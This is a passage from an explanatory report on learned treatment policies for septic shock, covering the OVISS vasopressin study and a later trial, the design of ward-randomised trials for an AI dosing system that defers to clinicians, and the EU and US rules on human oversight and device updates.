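A learned policy can also be useful without being used on patients, if it suggests a treatment strategy that researchers can test in a trial. One example comes from the OVISS study of septic shock, in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little agreement on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

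| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Treatment that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). But the association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour time steps, gave every part of the reward equal weight or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. An unrecorded variable could also explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.5. The records lacked the source of the infection and the time until doctors controlled it.

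Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that bedside use requires randomised trials. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah takes OVISS as support for starting vasopressin earlier, but doesn't think it shows that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises treating most outputs of such models as hypotheses, not prescriptions.

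A large trial has now tested a simpler form of this hypothesis. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports on 3,959 patients in hospitals that followed a policy of starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Within 28 days, 31.8 percent of patients had died under the lower threshold and 33.0 percent under the higher one, which was not a significant benefit. OVISS had also linked its rule to less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, but in the trial the median number of days without that therapy was 29 under both policies.

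The trial was not designed to test OVISS. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists what appears to be the same trial with a start date of February 2024, a year before OVISS came out. The trial's fixed thresholds also leave out most of what the learned rule uses, such as lactate and the time since shock began.

The trial also cannot rule out a benefit of the size OVISS suggests. If the odds ratio of 0.81 were causal, it would lower a death rate of 33 percent to about 28.5 percent. But among the patients whose care was most likely to differ, 68 percent received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43 percent under the higher one. If only that extra quarter of patients benefited, average mortality would fall by about 1.1 points, well within the margin of error for a trial of this size, which is at least 3 points either way. The result is still a good reason not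 to give vasopressin early to nearly everyone because of OVISS, since a rule that starts it in 87 percent of patients isn't very selective. A new trial would have to compare the learned rule directly with a simple threshold to show that the rule adds something.

### What a trial of a deferral rule would compare

A system that sets treatment by itself can be tested in a randomised trial. HealthDay's *AI-Managed Oxygen Promotes More Stable Oxygen Levels In Patients* (2026) describes a trial of 300 patients in which a device that adjusted oxygen automatically kept them in the target range 85 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when staff adjusted it. Oxygen is an easier case than sepsis dosing because a sensor shows within minutes whether the last change worked.

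A trial of a deferral rule in sepsis would need three groups of wards. In the first, clinicians would treat patients without the policy. In the second, they would see the policy's dose for each decision and could override it. In the third, the policy would set the dose and call a clinician when the deferral rule required it. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether the whole system helps patients, and comparing it with the second would show whether a learned rule does better than clinicians who catch the policy's errors themselves.

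Letting clinicians override any recommendation could be hard to improve on. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system on 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the advice. The deferral wards wouldn't necessarily need better outcomes than the override wards, though, because equal outcomes with a fifth of the decisions going to clinicians would still save a great deal of work.

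Randomising wards would be better than randomising individual patients, because patients on a ward share the same clinicians. A doctor who sees the policy's doses for one patient may dose the next one differently, and a call about one patient delays care for another. Each ward could use the three arrangements in turn, as in the vasopressin trial, which a University of Aberdeen page describes as a cluster-crossover design. Detecting a difference between death rates of 30 and 27 percent in any two arrangements would take about 10,650 patients in total, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

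A smaller trial could randomise single decisions. Where the estimated value gap is close to the deferral cost, deferring and acting are expected to be about equally good, so the system could choose between them at random. This would test the rule where its choice is least certain, without knowingly giving anyone a much worse option. Randomising through the hospital's electronic health record could make such a trial practical. A Cleveland Clinic pilot with a planned 300 patients, listed in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, already does this.

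The main outcome should be survival among all patients, whether or not the system deferred. The trial should also record the deferral rate, the time from each call to the clinician's decision, and the share of all calls that led to a decision within, say, ten minutes.

Outcomes in deferred cases are harder to interpret. If the system defers for the sickest patients, comparing them with others on the same ward would make deferral look harmful. The researchers could instead run the deferral rule silently on the clinician-only wards and compare deferred patients with those the rule would have deferred there. This comparison is fair only for the first decision, before the treatments diverge, because the policy's treatment then affects which patients reach a deferral. A silent trial has the same limitation, because it measures how often the rule would defer for patients treated by clinicians,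 not for patients treated by the policy.

### Human oversight and updates in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, and a program that sets doses in intensive care would almost certainly need that assessment.

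The Act doesn't require a person to approve every dose, so a system could act by itself between deferrals. But a deferral rule alone would not satisfy the duty, because clinicians would then check the system's work only when it deferred. They must also be able to step in at other times. A ward would therefore need a display of current doses, a way to stop the system, and trained staff with time to watch it, which would use up some of the labour the system saves.

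As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. In December 2025 it also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the law on devices. Developers should therefore check which text is in force before they plan a launch.

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Among other things, the software must make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that gives doses on its own can't meet this condition, so it would need the FDA's authorisation as a device. Software that only suggests doses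 might be exempt, but not if the decision is so urgent that the health professional has no time to check the reasoning.

EU and US law both let a developer plan updates in advance. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change that the original assessment covered doesn't count as substantial. The FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes within the plan need no new application.

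Under these rules, regulators could reasonably treat learning a new deferral rule at each hospital as a change to the device, even if the approved policy stays fixed. The new rule changes which of the policy's recommended doses reach patients without a clinician's review. A developer would therefore do well to include the deferral rule in the original application, along with limits on how far each hospital may adjust it, the minimum number of local records required, and a silent test before each new version takes effect.
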